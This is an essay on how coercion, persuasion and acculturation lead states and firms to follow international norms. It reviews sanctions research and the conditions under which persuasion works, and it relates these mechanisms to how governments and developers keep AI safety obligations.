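# Persuasion, Acculturation and Coercion: How States and Firms Come to Follow International Norms, and What This Means for AI Safety Obligations

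## Three ways a state can be brought to follow an international norm

International norms are shared standards for how states, and sometimes companies and other organizations, should behave. Treaties spell out some of them, such as the prohibition of torture, while others rest on custom or unwritten expectations. Governments follow these norms for three kinds of reasons: officials respond to material penalties and rewards (coercion), find an argument convincing (persuasion), or conform to a group of states whose regard matters to them (acculturation). Two law professors, Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks (2004), set out this division in *How to Influence States* with human rights law in mind.

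Why states follow international law needs explaining because it has no central enforcer. Police may come for a driver who ignores a court summons, but no world police force comes for a government that jails its critics. *Socializing States* (Goodman and Jinks, 2013) starts from this problem, since it is not obvious how human rights law could matter without an enforcer. Yet governments do sometimes change their laws and conduct to fit it. Domestic law may also differ less from international law than it seems. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) draws on a group of legal scholars at the University of Chicago who argued that successful domestic law also depends on the social norms around it. One of their examples was how gentlemen in the American South gave up duelling. If people keep many domestic rules for reasons other than policing, the lack of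 a world police force does not by itself make international law ineffective.

AI safety obligations, the duties and pledges to assess, limit or disclose the severe risks of advanced AI systems, are also hard to enforce. No world authority can compel a government to keep one, and a developer can drop a voluntary pledge it wrote for itself. Whether governments and developers keep these obligations through a change of government or a costly race between competitors will depend largely on whether they comply out of fear of penalties, conviction or concern for their standing.

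### Norm, socialization, compliance, internalization

The usual definition of a *norm*, from Finnemore and Sikkink, is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm may therefore bind only democracies, or only nuclear powers. Norms differ from other rules and regularities in having what the two political scientists call "oughtness". People disapprove when someone breaks a norm and may praise those who keep it. Diplomats everywhere use email, but this is not a norm, because nobody thinks worse of one who prefers the telephone. A diplomat who opened a colleague's sealed letters would meet with disgust, because that does break a norm. When a norm is very deeply held, keeping it draws no reaction, because nobody imagines doing otherwise.

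A norm can exist while some states break it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which was still using land mines in South Korea when they wrote but took the trouble to explain why it had to, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against mines. They keep the existence of a norm separate from the behaviour it may influence, because a researcher who infers the norm from the behaviour and then uses the norm to explain that behaviour is reasoning in a circle. Norms also vary in how much agreement they have, and some hold in only one region. Calling something a norm does not imply approval of it, since slavery and imperial rule both rested on norms that their supporters thought right.

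*Socialization* is the process by which an actor takes on the norms of a group (Checkel, 2017, *Socialization and violence*). Some writers reserve the term for cases that end in real acceptance. In the wider sense it covers all three mechanisms, so a government that adopts a norm under threat has also been socialized in a way. "Government" is shorthand here. Goodman and Jinks (2005), in *International Law and State Socialization*, concede to their critics that nobody coerces, persuades or acculturates a state as such. These mechanisms act on ministers, judges, generals and civil servants, and the state's practice results from their effects on these people.

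*Compliance* is conduct that matches what a rule requires, whatever the motive. A landlocked country with no ships complies with a ban on whaling, even though nobody has influenced it. A government that signs a treaty but does not do what it requires is not complying. Goodman and Jinks point out that a state may also refuse to ratify a treaty while accepting its substance.

*Internalization* is acceptance of a norm as right in itself, so that an actor follows it without outside pressure. An official can internalize a norm by thinking it through, or by growing so used to it that no alternative comes to mind. Internalization and compliance often occur separately. A cabinet may keep a rule it despises because the consequences of breaking it would be too severe, while another may sincerely believe in a rule that its untrained police regularly break.

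### One reform with three possible motives

Suppose a country lets its police hold a suspect for six months before he sees a judge. International standards allow only a few days. The parliament then cuts the limit to three days, and the police obey.

In the coercion version of the story, a large trading partner has threatened to close its market to the country's textiles until the detentions stop. The finance minister adds up the loss, and the cabinet decides that giving way is cheaper, though nobody's opinion of long detention has changed.

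In a second version, the state is persuaded without being threatened. Interior ministry officials spend a year meeting foreign judges and police chiefs, who argue that long detention produces false confessions and is hard to reconcile with the country's own constitution. The officials weigh the case and come to agree with it.

In the remaining version, the state gives up long detention through acculturation. Every other member of the regional organization has already given up the practice, and the country's diplomats are tired of being the only delegation that defends it. The president wants the country to count as a modern state and believes modern states do not do this. No one has threatened the country, and no one in the cabinet has asked whether long detention is wrong or how much money keeping it would cost. In real cases, it can be hard to distinguish lost standing from a material cost,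 or copying from agreeing.

The three countries look alike on the day of the vote, but they should start to differ once whatever led each of them to reform is gone.

In the coerced country, long detention should return if the trading partner lifts its threat and the police still find the practice useful. Inertia may slow the return, since repealing a law takes effort, but the country no longer has its motive for keeping the law. Even while the threat remains, the practice should return in places where nobody can see what happens, such as a remote police station, because a penalty works only on conduct that somebody detects.

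In the persuaded country, the reform should last even if the foreign judges leave and never make contact again, because the officials themselves accept the reasons for it. But a wave of bombings might convince the same officials that long detention saves lives after all. Persuasion changes the minds of individuals, so the reform might also be lost if an election replaces these officials with people who never attended the meetings.

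The acculturated country's compliance depends on the group. The pressure to comply weakens if several neighbours bring long detention back and nobody thinks less of them, or if a new president turns away from those neighbours and looks for approval elsewhere. A gap between law and practice is also likely, because the group can see the country's laws more easily than how long it detains people.

Goodman and Jinks argue that acculturation is a process that can end in unconditional acceptance. After twenty years, the country's police may have forgotten that anyone ever did things differently, and the break-up of the regional organization might then change very little. The prediction of relapse is therefore safest for the early years of a reform. Goodman and Jinks also claim that coercion and persuasion both have trouble sustaining change over time without some acculturation. This is better treated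 as a hypothesis, because they make the claim in a short reply to critics and support it with one sociological article from 1977.

### Kelman's model of social influence

Much of the reasoning in the invented case goes back to the social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who distinguished three processes of influence in a 1956 prize essay and summarized the model in a 1961 article. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) recalls that he began by contrasting public conformity, where people only go along outwardly, with private acceptance, where they change their minds. Religious converts, victims of "brainwashing" and psychotherapy patients fit neither category. They did come to hold new beliefs, but they had not made those beliefs fully part of their own values and still relied heavily on outside support to keep them. He therefore added a third process between these two.

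He called them compliance, identification and internalization. In *compliance*, people accept influence to get a favourable reaction, such as a reward or approval. In *identification*, they accept it to establish or keep up a relationship that is part of how they see themselves. They may do what their role in the relationship requires, as a patient does with a doctor, or model themselves on the other person. In *internalization*, they accept influence because the new conduct fits their values.

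Compliance is likely when the influencing party controls something the target needs and uses it to narrow the target's choices. Identification depends on attractiveness, the qualities that make a continued relationship desirable, and on making clear what the relationship requires. Internalization depends on credibility, which Kelman divides into expertness and trustworthiness, and it works by changing the target's view of which means serve the target's ends. Applied to states, this suggests that rich, admired and trusted governments have different means of influence, and that wealth alone will not give a government the influence that comes from admiration or trust.

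Kelman also describes when each kind of conduct appears and what ends it. Conduct based on compliance appears when the influencing party can observe it, directly or indirectly. Conduct based on identification appears when the person has the relationship in mind, whether or not anyone is observing. Internalized conduct appears whenever the values behind it bear on the issue, though other values or the demands of the situation may still override it. Each kind ends when the person changes his view of what sustained it: the prospect of reward for compliance, the worth of the relationship for identification, and the best way to serve his values for internalization.

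Applying Kelman's model to states raises two problems. First, he developed it for individuals receiving single, one-way messages meant to change one attitude. He later extended it to long relationships, to citizens' ties with their political system and to peacemaking between groups, but applying it to a cabinet still assumes that a cabinet responds to influence as a person does. Second, his term "compliance" is confusing because he uses it for a motive, whereas international lawyers use it for conduct, whatever the motive. His category also covers seeking approval as well as reward, so a government that gives way only to escape criticism is an example of compliance for Kelman but of acculturation for Goodman and Jinks.

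### Goodman and Jinks's labels, and the rival ones

Before Goodman and Jinks published their 2004 article, most writing on international law assumed that a treaty body must either coerce states or persuade them. They argued that in human rights, structural obstacles stand in the way of both, and that much state behaviour looked like neither. They wanted acculturation recognized as a separate process, with its own implications for which states a treaty should admit, how precise its obligations should be and how to enforce them. They did not claim that acculturation was the strongest of the three, and they say so explicitly in their 2005 reply.

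The 2013 book uses "material inducement" for the mechanism that the 2004 article calls "coercion". The change is mostly in the label, since the 2005 reply already describes coercion as the use of material rewards and punishments. The later term fits the rewards better. An offer of aid in return for a reform belongs to this mechanism as much as a trade embargo does, but few people would call it coercion. The book also lists mimicry, the pursuit of status and prestige, and identification with others as parts of acculturation.

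Political scientists have also classified these mechanisms in other ways. Checkel's *Why Comply?* describes an older debate between rationalists, who explained compliance by coercion and material incentives, and constructivists (scholars who stress shared ideas and identities), who explained it by norms and social learning. The three-way division splits the constructivist side into people who have been convinced and people who want to belong. Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, uses three different mechanisms: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion. Johnston's *Social States*, a book about China's part in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000, uses mimicking, social influence and persuasion. Johnston wanted to explain cooperation that does not serve a state's material power, so he leaves out material pressure,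 and two of his three mechanisms fall on the social side.

| Work | Material penalties and rewards | Belonging and standing | Conviction on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelman | compliance (also covers approval) | identification | internalization |
| Goodman and Jinks, 2004 | coercion | acculturation | persuasion |
| Goodman and Jinks, 2013 | material inducement | acculturation | persuasion |
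| Checkel | strategic calculation | role playing | normative suasion |
| Johnston | (no counterpart) | mimicking; social influence | persuasion |

The columns match only roughly. In Kelman's row, for instance, internalization is a process of influence, but most writers on international norms use the word for an end state that a process may or may not reach.

*Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights* (Goodman and Jinks, 2013) discusses a model by Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink whose four mechanisms are coercion, incentives, persuasion and capacity-building. Capacity-building falls outside the three-way typology, which covers only a state's motives for following a norm. The country in the invented case might sincerely want to bring every suspect before a judge within three days but have too few judges to do it. Money for courts would help in that case, but threats,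 arguments or the example of its neighbours would not.

### Pure types and mixed cases

Coercion, persuasion and acculturation are ideal types, simplified descriptions that help an observer analyse real cases, most of which involve more than one of them. Ministers in the same cabinet may vote for a bill for different reasons. The finance minister may be worried about textile exports, while the justice minister has read the research on false confessions and the foreign minister dreads criticism at the next summit. A single event can also combine all three mechanisms. When an admired group of states votes to impose sanctions, it threatens a loss of trade, gives its reasons and makes its disapproval public, and the target's officials may respond to any or all of these.

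Goodman and Jinks doubt that such a mixture is stronger than any single mechanism. They call the assumption that the mechanisms broadly support one another empirically suspect, because adding one can sometimes weaken another.

The three mechanisms differ in a state's motive for following a norm. Goodman and Jinks accept that a change in behaviour cannot show which mechanism was at work, because all three change behaviour. A state might empty a detention cell because it was threatened, because it was persuaded, or because it wanted to fit in. To tell these apart, a researcher needs other evidence, such as what officials wrote to one another before a vote, or what the police did in the year after a trade threat ended.

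## Coercion: how material penalties and rewards change conduct

Coercion attaches material penalties to breaking a norm or rewards to keeping it, without changing a government's opinion of the norm. Sanctions researchers call the government applying the pressure the "sender" and the government under pressure the "target". The sender first makes a demand, which must be clear enough for both sides to know whether the target has met it. It adds a threat, such as an import ban or a freeze on bank accounts, or an offer, such as aid or membership of a bloc like the European Union. It then needs a way to monitor the target, and must decide whether to carry out the threat if it discovers a breach or deliver the reward if the target complies.

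The target tries to foresee all this before it chooses. According to Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, it in theory weighs the costs of the sanctions against the benefits of continuing its policy. But only the costs its rulers feel affect the decision. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, explains that sanctions can work directly, by convincing the government that the issue is not worth the economic cost, or indirectly, by leading the public to press the government to concede or to overthrow it. A dictator who has little to fear from his public may hardly feel a loss that ruins thousands of textile workers.

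### When compliance pays

Suppose that breaking the norm brings the target a gain G. The sender detects a violation with probability d and punishes a detected violation with probability s, so the chance of punishment is d × s. The penalty is F, and R is a reward that only a complying government receives. A government that cares about nothing else will comply when

d × s × F + R > G

The invented country holds suspects for six months before they see a judge, a practice its cabinet values at $30 million a year. A trading partner threatens to ban its textiles if the detentions continue, which would cost the country $100 million. The cabinet sees a 50% chance that the partner will find out about continued detentions. Even then, it sees only a 50% chance of a ban, because the partner's own retailers want cheap cloth. The expected penalty is therefore $25 million, less than the practice is worth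 to the cabinet, so the cabinet keeps it. Each row below changes only one term.

| Change | Expected penalty plus reward ($ million) | Gain from violation ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 | 30 | violates |
| Detection rises to 80% | 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 | 30 | complies |
| Punishment after detection rises to 80% | 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 | 30 | complies |
| Penalty rises to $160 million | 0.5 × 0.5 × 160 = 40 | 30 | complies |
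| Partner adds a $10 million reward | 25 + 10 = 35 | 30 | complies |
| Gain falls to $20 million | 25 | 20 | complies |
| Gain rises to $60 million | 25 | 60 | violates |

Deterrence depends on the product of detection, the willingness to punish and the size of the penalty, so raising any of them by 60% has the same effect. But a heavy penalty is a poor substitute for detection. If the partner could detect only 5% of violations, the ban would have to cost the country more than $1.2 billion to deter it. A ban that large would also hurt the partner's importers, so the cabinet might well doubt that the partner would impose it.

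The effect of a reward also depends on detection. The table assumes that a violator never gets the money. If the partner pays unless it catches a violation, a cabinet that cheats still has a 50 percent chance of collecting the $10 million, so the reward adds only $5 million to the incentive to comply. The total incentive is then $30 million, and the cabinet has no reason to prefer either course.

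The same calculation shows how a coerced reform can be reversed. Suppose the cabinet complied because detection had risen to 80%, and the partner then elects a government with less interest in foreign prisons. If the chance of punishment after detection falls from 50% to 10%, the expected penalty drops from $40 million to $8 million, which is again less than the cabinet gains from long detention. Some governments deliberately use this dependence on outside pressure. *Changing state structures* describes how developing countries sign trade agreements with the United States and Europe partly to make reforms last, since a later government that reversed them would lose export markets.

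No real cabinet knows these numbers, and many would refuse to assign a number to national pride or their own survival. The inequality is mainly useful for identifying which term caused a threat to fail.

### How often sanctions succeed

Hufbauer and colleagues have built the best-known record of sanctions. They score each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They call the episode a success if the product of the two scores is at least 9. This threshold is fairly low, since an episode meets it if the sender partly achieved its goal and sanctions made a modest contribution. But if the sender got everything it wanted and sanctions played only a minor part, the episode scores 8 and counts as a failure.

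By this rule, Hufbauer and colleagues found 70 successes in 204 episodes between the First World War and 2000, or 34%. A later table on Cato Unbound, which runs to 2014, gives about the same rate. The rate varied widely by goal. Senders that wanted a modest change, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded in 51% of episodes, while those trying to change a regime or make it democratic succeeded in 31%. Attempts to disrupt military adventures succeeded in 21%, though there were only 19 such episodes. The lower rate for regime change fits the inequality, since a government gains much more from staying in power than from keeping one political prisoner in jail.

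Pape reached a far lower figure. He re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the project's 1990 edition, and counted a case only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the concession came after the sanctions or the threat of them, and there was no more credible explanation for it. Only five of the 40 qualified, or about 4% of all 115 cases.

Pape put 18 of the supposed successes down to force. India imposed sanctions on the princely state of Hyderabad in 1948, for instance, but the Indian army then conquered it in four days. In eight other cases he found no evidence that the target had made the concessions. He classed six as trade disputes, in which the sender wanted better terms of trade rather than a change in political conduct, and thought three impossible to decide. In the case of Taiwan, Hufbauer and colleagues write that it yielded to mild American pressure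 in the 1970s and gave up building a nuclear reprocessing plant, but Pape counts this as a failure because Taiwan went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising not to.

Much of the gap arises because Pape and Hufbauer and colleagues ask different questions. Pape asks whether sanctions can achieve political goals by themselves, so he gives them no credit for weakening a target that an army then defeats. He also excludes economic warfare, which weakens an enemy's military production, and strategic embargoes, which deny an enemy particular goods whatever it does. The distinction between sanctions and strategic embargoes matters for export controls on advanced AI chips. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions contributed usefully, usually alongside diplomacy and sometimes alongside troops. Pape's count is therefore more relevant to whether a trade threat alone will stop a government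 from torturing people.

Pape's own method, however, tends to undercount sanctions' successes. He rechecked only the cases counted as successes, so his corrections could only lower the success rate. He also credits a military threat rather than sanctions when the target conceded soon after the threat but long after the sanctions began, unless its leaders said otherwise at the time. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it works against sanctions that do their damage slowly. Rhodesia's white government held out against sanctions for well over a decade before giving up in 1979. Pape attributes its concession to the guerrilla war, noting that the sanctions had little effect on the economy for their first ten years. He may be right, but the same rule could mislead in other cases.

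The original scores also rest on judgement. *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, by Kimberly Elliott, who co-authored the project, lists qualitative data, very different cases and missing variables among the reasons it is difficult to generalize from the scores. The 34% is better treated as a rough summary of expert opinion than as the chance that the next set of sanctions will work.

A third project, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, is broader. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) reports on 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. Almost half of all cases (672) concern only trade. The target gave way partly or fully in 27% of all cases, or in 37.5% of those with a known outcome. If negotiated settlements also count as successes, these figures rise to 41% and 56%.

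So the same dataset yields rates from 27% to 56%, depending on how its user treats compromises and missing outcomes. These rates don't contradict Pape's 4%, because the dataset includes the trade disputes that he excludes, and it records whether the target gave way but not how much the sanctions contributed.

### Threats that never become sanctions

A list of imposed sanctions leaves out the targets that gave in when threatened. This creates a selection effect, because the cases researchers can easily see differ systematically from the ones they miss. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) found that only five of the 116 cases in the older Hufbauer data had ended at the threat stage.

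Game theory suggests that many more threats should work before sanctions are imposed. Sanctions cost both sides money, so a target that expects to give in eventually would do better to give in at once, and a sender that knows its target will never give in would do better not to make the threat. If both sides knew everything about each other and could split any demand into parts, every threat would work and nobody would ever impose sanctions.

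Governments do impose sanctions, and Drezner reviews explanations from various models. Each side may misjudge how determined the other is. Some demands allow no compromise. Rivals who expect further disputes may also fear that conceding now will weaken them next time. Governments therefore impose sanctions disproportionately in the hard cases.

Suppose senders make 100 threats and 60 targets give in immediately. The senders impose sanctions on the other 40, and 10 of those give in later. A researcher who can see only the imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 25%, instead of the 70% for threats and sanctions together.

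Drezner tested the idea on 195 cases in which the United States used or threatened sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or the environment. American law requires officials to announce such threats formally, so there is a record even of threats that worked without sanctions being imposed. In 69% of the cases, the United States never imposed the sanctions. Targets made significant concessions in 66.7% of those cases, compared with 41.7% of the cases in which it did impose them. In environmental cases, the rates were 92% and 53%. In trade disputes, they were 56% and 33%, but with only 15 imposed sanctions, the difference fell just short of even a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

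These disputes are less serious than the security disputes Pape had in mind, and one could object that states concede more easily when little is at stake. Drezner answers that small stakes would raise the success rate at both stages, so they cannot explain the gap between them. He also points to threats that worked in more serious disputes. In 2001, for example, the United States threatened to withdraw aid from Yugoslavia, whose government then arrested its former president, Slobodan Milošević, and handed him over to the UN war crimes tribunal.

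The larger dataset also provides evidence, though weaker, that threats succeed more often than imposed sanctions. Counting settlements as successes, Morgan and colleagues find 262 successes at the threat stage, or 46% of the threats that went no further, and 314 after sanctions began, or 37% of the imposed sanctions.

This does not mean that threatening a stubborn government will work better than punishing it, because the targets that gave in early were probably easier to move. Drezner also concedes a bias in the other direction. Senders may keep quiet when they expect to fail, so the threats they do make are the ones more likely to work. The selection effect is a good reason to think that coercion works more often than a list of famous embargoes suggests, but it is no reason to expect that Cuba would have yielded to a sterner warning.

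### The enforcement deficit

The effectiveness of a threat depends on how willing the sender is to carry it out, and doing so costs money. Drezner cites an estimate that sanctions cost the United States $18 billion a year in lost exports. But everyone benefits when other states respect a norm, including the governments that kept trading with the offender.

Suppose ten trading partners each value an end to long detention at $5 million. A ban by any one of them would end it, but would cost that partner $8 million. The ten together would gain $50 million in benefits, but the partner that imposed the ban would be $3 million worse off, so each waits for another to act. States therefore punish less than is in their common interest, which is called an enforcement deficit. The target can predict this too, so it lowers its estimate of the probability of punishment towards zero.

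Governments that do act often act half-heartedly. When Italy invaded Abyssinia in 1935, Britain and France wanted the League of Nations to stop the invasion but were afraid of driving Italy into an alliance with Germany. The League left oil off its list of banned exports to Italy, even though losing oil would have hurt Italy most. In the 1990s the United States passed a law to punish foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas, then waived the penalties for European firms. Hufbauer and colleagues add that a government may choose weak sanctions because it cares less about the dispute than its target does.

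When states impose sanctions together, they share the cost and cut the target off from other suppliers. Under the strict definition of success, Morgan and colleagues found that multilateral sanctions worked in 51% of cases and unilateral ones in 31%. But cooperation may not explain the whole difference, because states may find it easiest to cooperate against targets that are already weak or have no allies. Hufbauer and colleagues consider cooperation useful but seldom decisive, and think that advocates of sanctions put too much faith in watertight embargoes.

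The deficit is especially severe in human rights. When exporters lose a foreign market, voters and companies press their government to retaliate, and it can answer a tariff with a tariff. When another country tortures prisoners, few voters at home lose anything, and their government cannot sensibly retaliate by torturing its own prisoners. Other states also cannot exclude the offender from the treaty's benefits, because a ban on torture mainly benefits people in the country that obeys it.

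Some environmental treaties have avoided this problem by restricting trade with non-members. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. It bars members from trading these chemicals, and certain goods that contain them, with states that neither join nor follow its rules. A small country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers, and its loss would grow with every new member.

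The members had a selfish reason to enforce the ban. They were giving up the chemicals anyway, and the ban kept outside producers from taking over their markets. Punishing an outsider protected their own firms at little expense, whereas an embargo over torture would be costly for the government imposing it and would hurt its firms. The protocol also rewards compliance through a fund that helps developing countries pay for the change.

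Every member of the United Nations has since joined. It is hard to say how much of this the trade ban explains, because substitutes for the chemicals became available in the same years and the fund made joining cheaper. The selection effect adds to the difficulty, because if the threat of a ban persuades countries to join, hardly any remain outside for the ban to apply to.

CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, uses trade in a similar way. It requires permits for trade in the animals and plants on its lists, which customs officers can check at the border. Its standing committee can recommend that members suspend trade in listed species with a country that persistently breaks the rules. A country that earns money from reptile skins or timber would lose income from a suspension, which falls on the same trade that the treaty regulates. A suspension does nothing to a smuggler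 who never applied for a permit, and a country with no such exports has little to lose from it.

### When sanctions make things worse

Pressure can also move a government in the wrong direction. Pape argues that unpopular rulers can often protect themselves and their supporters by shifting the economic burden onto opponents and groups without political power. If the sanctions were meant to improve the treatment of those groups, they add to the harm they were supposed to end. Nationalism can make this worse, because people who dislike their government may dislike giving in to foreigners even more. The near-total embargo on Iraq in the 1990s harmed civilians so much that Hufbauer and colleagues, in 2007, expected the United Nations not to authorize comprehensive sanctions again for several years.

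Coercion may also leave its target richer or freer of outside influence. In the 1970s the United States put economic pressure on Ethiopia's military government, partly over human rights. The Soviet Union responded by giving this brutal government more in aid than the sanctions had cost it. In 1977, after American criticism of its human rights record, Brazil cancelled its military aid agreement with the United States before Washington could threaten to withdraw the aid. This removed one of the few sources of leverage the Americans had.

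These cases show that sanctions can backfire, but not how often they do. The risk depends on the type of sanction and its goal. For example, a demand to free a prisoner gives rulers less reason to resist than a demand that they leave office. Sanctions may also improve the conduct of countries other than the target. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a statistical study by Petrescu, which found that sanctions against one side in a military conflict modestly deterred both that country and others in a similar position from starting new conflicts over the next five years.

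The main argument for travel bans and asset freezes aimed at leaders is that they should harm the public less than a general embargo. But they may also do less to change policy. According to CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), conventional trade and financial sanctions bring some meaningful change in behaviour about 40% of the time. Most targeted sanctions, among which it counts bans on luxury goods and measures against single industries, do so only about 20% of the time. Governments choose the type of sanction to suit the case, so these averages don't show what a different choice would have achieved. Still, a government that wants to spare the population may have to accept a smaller chance of changing the policy.

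## Persuasion: how argument changes minds and the conditions it needs

Persuasion, unlike sanctions, works by changing officials' opinions. Checkel borrows his definition from Richard Perloff, who writes on the psychology of persuasion. In this definition, one person tries to change another's belief, attitude or behaviour by sending a message, and the other has some freedom of choice. That freedom matters because an official who agrees with an argument backed by a trade threat may be responding only to the threat.

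Governments also change policy after talks that persuade nobody in this sense. Suppose foreign judges visit the interior ministry of the invented country that holds suspects for six months. The ministry might bargain, accepting a three-day limit in return for help with extraditions. In bargaining, each side knows what it wants and trades promises and threats to get it. Or the judges might win by manipulation, showing the ministry only the studies that suit them. Political scientists have long studied manipulation, going back to William Riker. Checkel treats it as a different process from argument because the two sides have no real exchange.

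Bayesian updating, the revision of a probability in the light of new evidence, is harder to separate from persuasion. Suppose the minister cares only about convictions that survive an appeal. He thinks there is a 30% chance that long detention produces many false confessions. The judges then show him a run of overturned convictions. He would expect such a run with 60% probability if long detention does produce many false confessions, and with 20% probability if it does not. His new estimate is

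(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

The minister may now give up long detention, but he still wants what he wanted before, and he would bring the practice back if a new method of interrogation made the confessions reliable. Persuasion in the strict sense also changes what he wants. He comes to think that the state should not hold anyone for months without a judge, even if every confession is true.

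Checkel's wording blurs this distinction. He defines persuasion as a change in attitudes about cause and effect, which also describes the minister's calculation, but he is interested in it because it can change what people want. In practice, a new belief about consequences often leads to a new preference. The difference becomes visible once the facts that first justified a reform have changed and the official has to decide whether to keep it.

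### From hearing an argument to wanting something else

Persuasion takes several steps and can stop at any of them. The official first has to pay attention, and busy ministers pay little attention to questions they regard as settled. He then considers whether the claims are true and whether the judges can answer his objections. If he accepts the argument, he gives up a belief, for example that long detention is a normal police tool. Finally, he redefines his ministry's interest. He used to think it lay in broad police powers, but now thinks it lies in having courts review arrests, so he is willing to use money and political favours to bring that about. An official who never reaches this last step may agree with the judges in private without changing what his ministry does.

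Goodman and Jinks describe two techniques that help an argument through these steps. *Framing* means presenting a norm so that it fits norms the audience already accepts. The judges do this when they quote the country's constitution instead of a treaty. *Cueing* means prompting people to think harder about a message they would otherwise dismiss, often by giving them information that conflicts with their view. A list of men who falsely confessed to murders before the police caught the real killers might have this effect.

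The choice of frame also affects what the audience comes to believe. Officials who object to long detention because it can produce false confessions may see no hurry to bring a suspect before a judge if nobody is interrogating him. Framing can become manipulation if the speaker chooses a frame only because it will work. It remains part of persuasion as long as the audience examines the claim itself.

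### Five conditions for persuasion

Checkel's *Why Comply?* offers five hypotheses about when argument is likely to change minds. He took them mainly from social psychology and calls them preliminary, because findings in that field sometimes contradict one another.

Officials are likely to be more open to argument when they face uncertainty because an issue is new, a crisis has broken out or a policy has badly failed. A minister whose policy seems to work has little reason to study the case against it, but once it fails, the minister needs to know why and will analyse new information carefully.

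**Few prior beliefs.** Persuasion should be easier if the official has few settled beliefs that contradict the message. A newcomer to the subject of long detention lacks the ready answers of a lawyer who has defended it for twenty years. Checkel, in *Persuasion in International Institutions* (2002), reports that several research projects found novices much easier to persuade. The pattern held for officials from weak East European states and from China, so the novices were probably not just giving way to stronger powers. Beliefs can also be settled in a country's institutions. If its constitution, laws and ministries all rest on the old norm, as German citizenship law did in the 1990s, even an open-minded official still has to deal with other people's belief in it.

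**A persuader from the in-group.** An argument should carry more weight if it comes from a respected member of a group to which the official belongs or wants to belong. A police chief is more likely to believe another police chief about interrogation than a campaigner who has never questioned a suspect, because he can assume that his colleague knows the work and also wants to catch criminals. This kind of persuasion is the closest to acculturation. It is still persuasion if the colleague's standing gets the argument a fair hearing, but it becomes acculturation if the official agrees only because he wants to be like his colleague, without judging the norm itself.

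**The persuader should give reasons and take objections seriously instead of lecturing.** An official who faces lectures or demands is likely to spend the meeting defending himself. Manner also affects trust. Risse, in *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* (2017), cites psychological research in which communicators were more persuasive when their audience thought them unbiased. A speaker who admits the weak points in his own case will probably seem less biased.

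Argument is more likely to change minds in a **private, unpoliticized setting**. When officials speak in public, voters, journalists and their own party may treat a change of mind as weakness. In a closed meeting on a technical question that attracts little public interest, they can try out an idea and drop it without anyone holding it against them.

Checkel's 2002 paper adds that small groups make persuasion easier. Their members can answer one another's objections, whereas delegates in a large assembly mostly take turns to speak. Laboratory experiments have also found that discussion in small groups makes people feel they belong together, so after a few weeks of meetings, participants could come to see a foreign expert as one of their own.

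In the same paper, Checkel stresses the loyalties that officials bring with them. A delegate usually belongs to a ministry and perhaps a party, and he may have to report to a superior who has never met the other delegates. Checkel draws on colleagues who studied officials in European Union committees and concluded that research on persuasion there will fail unless it takes these existing ties into account. Otherwise, a researcher might credit a committee with converting someone who was already in favour when he arrived.

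The conditions for persuasion do not always occur together. A crisis makes officials uncertain, but it also brings in journalists and party leaders, so a meeting can lose its privacy when its members have most reason to listen. The war in Bosnia hardened positions in this way on a Council of Europe committee on national minorities. Successful persuasion is also not always desirable. Checkel compares some of it to "groupthink", in which a close group talks itself into a poor decision. A friendly meeting of police chiefs, for example, might well conclude that six months is too short.

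A rationalist could accept part of this list without believing that preferences change. Bayesians with weak prior beliefs are more affected by evidence, so uncertainty and inexperience should help them learn too. Checkel replies that a Bayesian would learn much the same whatever the others said or did during the meeting. The hypotheses about the speaker's group, the speaker's manner and the privacy of the room are therefore better tests of whether argument itself matters. But they are hard to test separately, because Checkel's studies, as he admits, involve many possible causes and few cases. The committees where persuasion seems to have worked tended to be both small and unpoliticized.

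### Risse's theory of arguing

Checkel focuses mostly on the people taking part in a discussion, while the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas focuses more on what they have to take for granted in order to argue honestly. Risse applied Habermas's ideas to diplomacy in his 2000 article *Let's Argue!*, reprinted in his 2017 collection. Political scientists already distinguished between people who calculate what will serve their interests and people who follow the rules that fit their role. Risse added a third group, people who try to find out together what is true or right and are prepared to give up their own view if someone has a better argument.

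In such a discussion, anyone may ask whether what a speaker says is true, whether the norm he relies on is right, and whether he means what he says. Argument can help answer the first two questions. Sincerity is harder to establish, because listeners can compare the speaker's words with his deeds but ultimately have to trust him.

Much diplomatic talk falls short of this. Risse uses Frank Schimmelfennig's term "rhetorical action" for offering reasons to change other people's minds with no intention of changing one's own. If everyone does this, no one will be convinced, so rhetoric can succeed only if at least one listener is open to argument. Risse thinks rhetoric nevertheless often develops into real arguing, because speakers who want to convince a sceptical audience cannot keep repeating themselves and have to answer objections with better and better justifications.

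Habermas sets demanding conditions for arguing. Participants must be able to see a question from one another's point of view. They need what he calls a common lifeworld, a stock of shared experience, language and norms they can appeal to. They must also treat one another as equals and keep the discussion public and open to everyone with an interest in it, without force or rank affecting the result. Habermas thinks people who argue have to assume that these conditions are met, because there would be little point in giving reasons to someone who could respond only to force. He does not claim that real discussions meet them.

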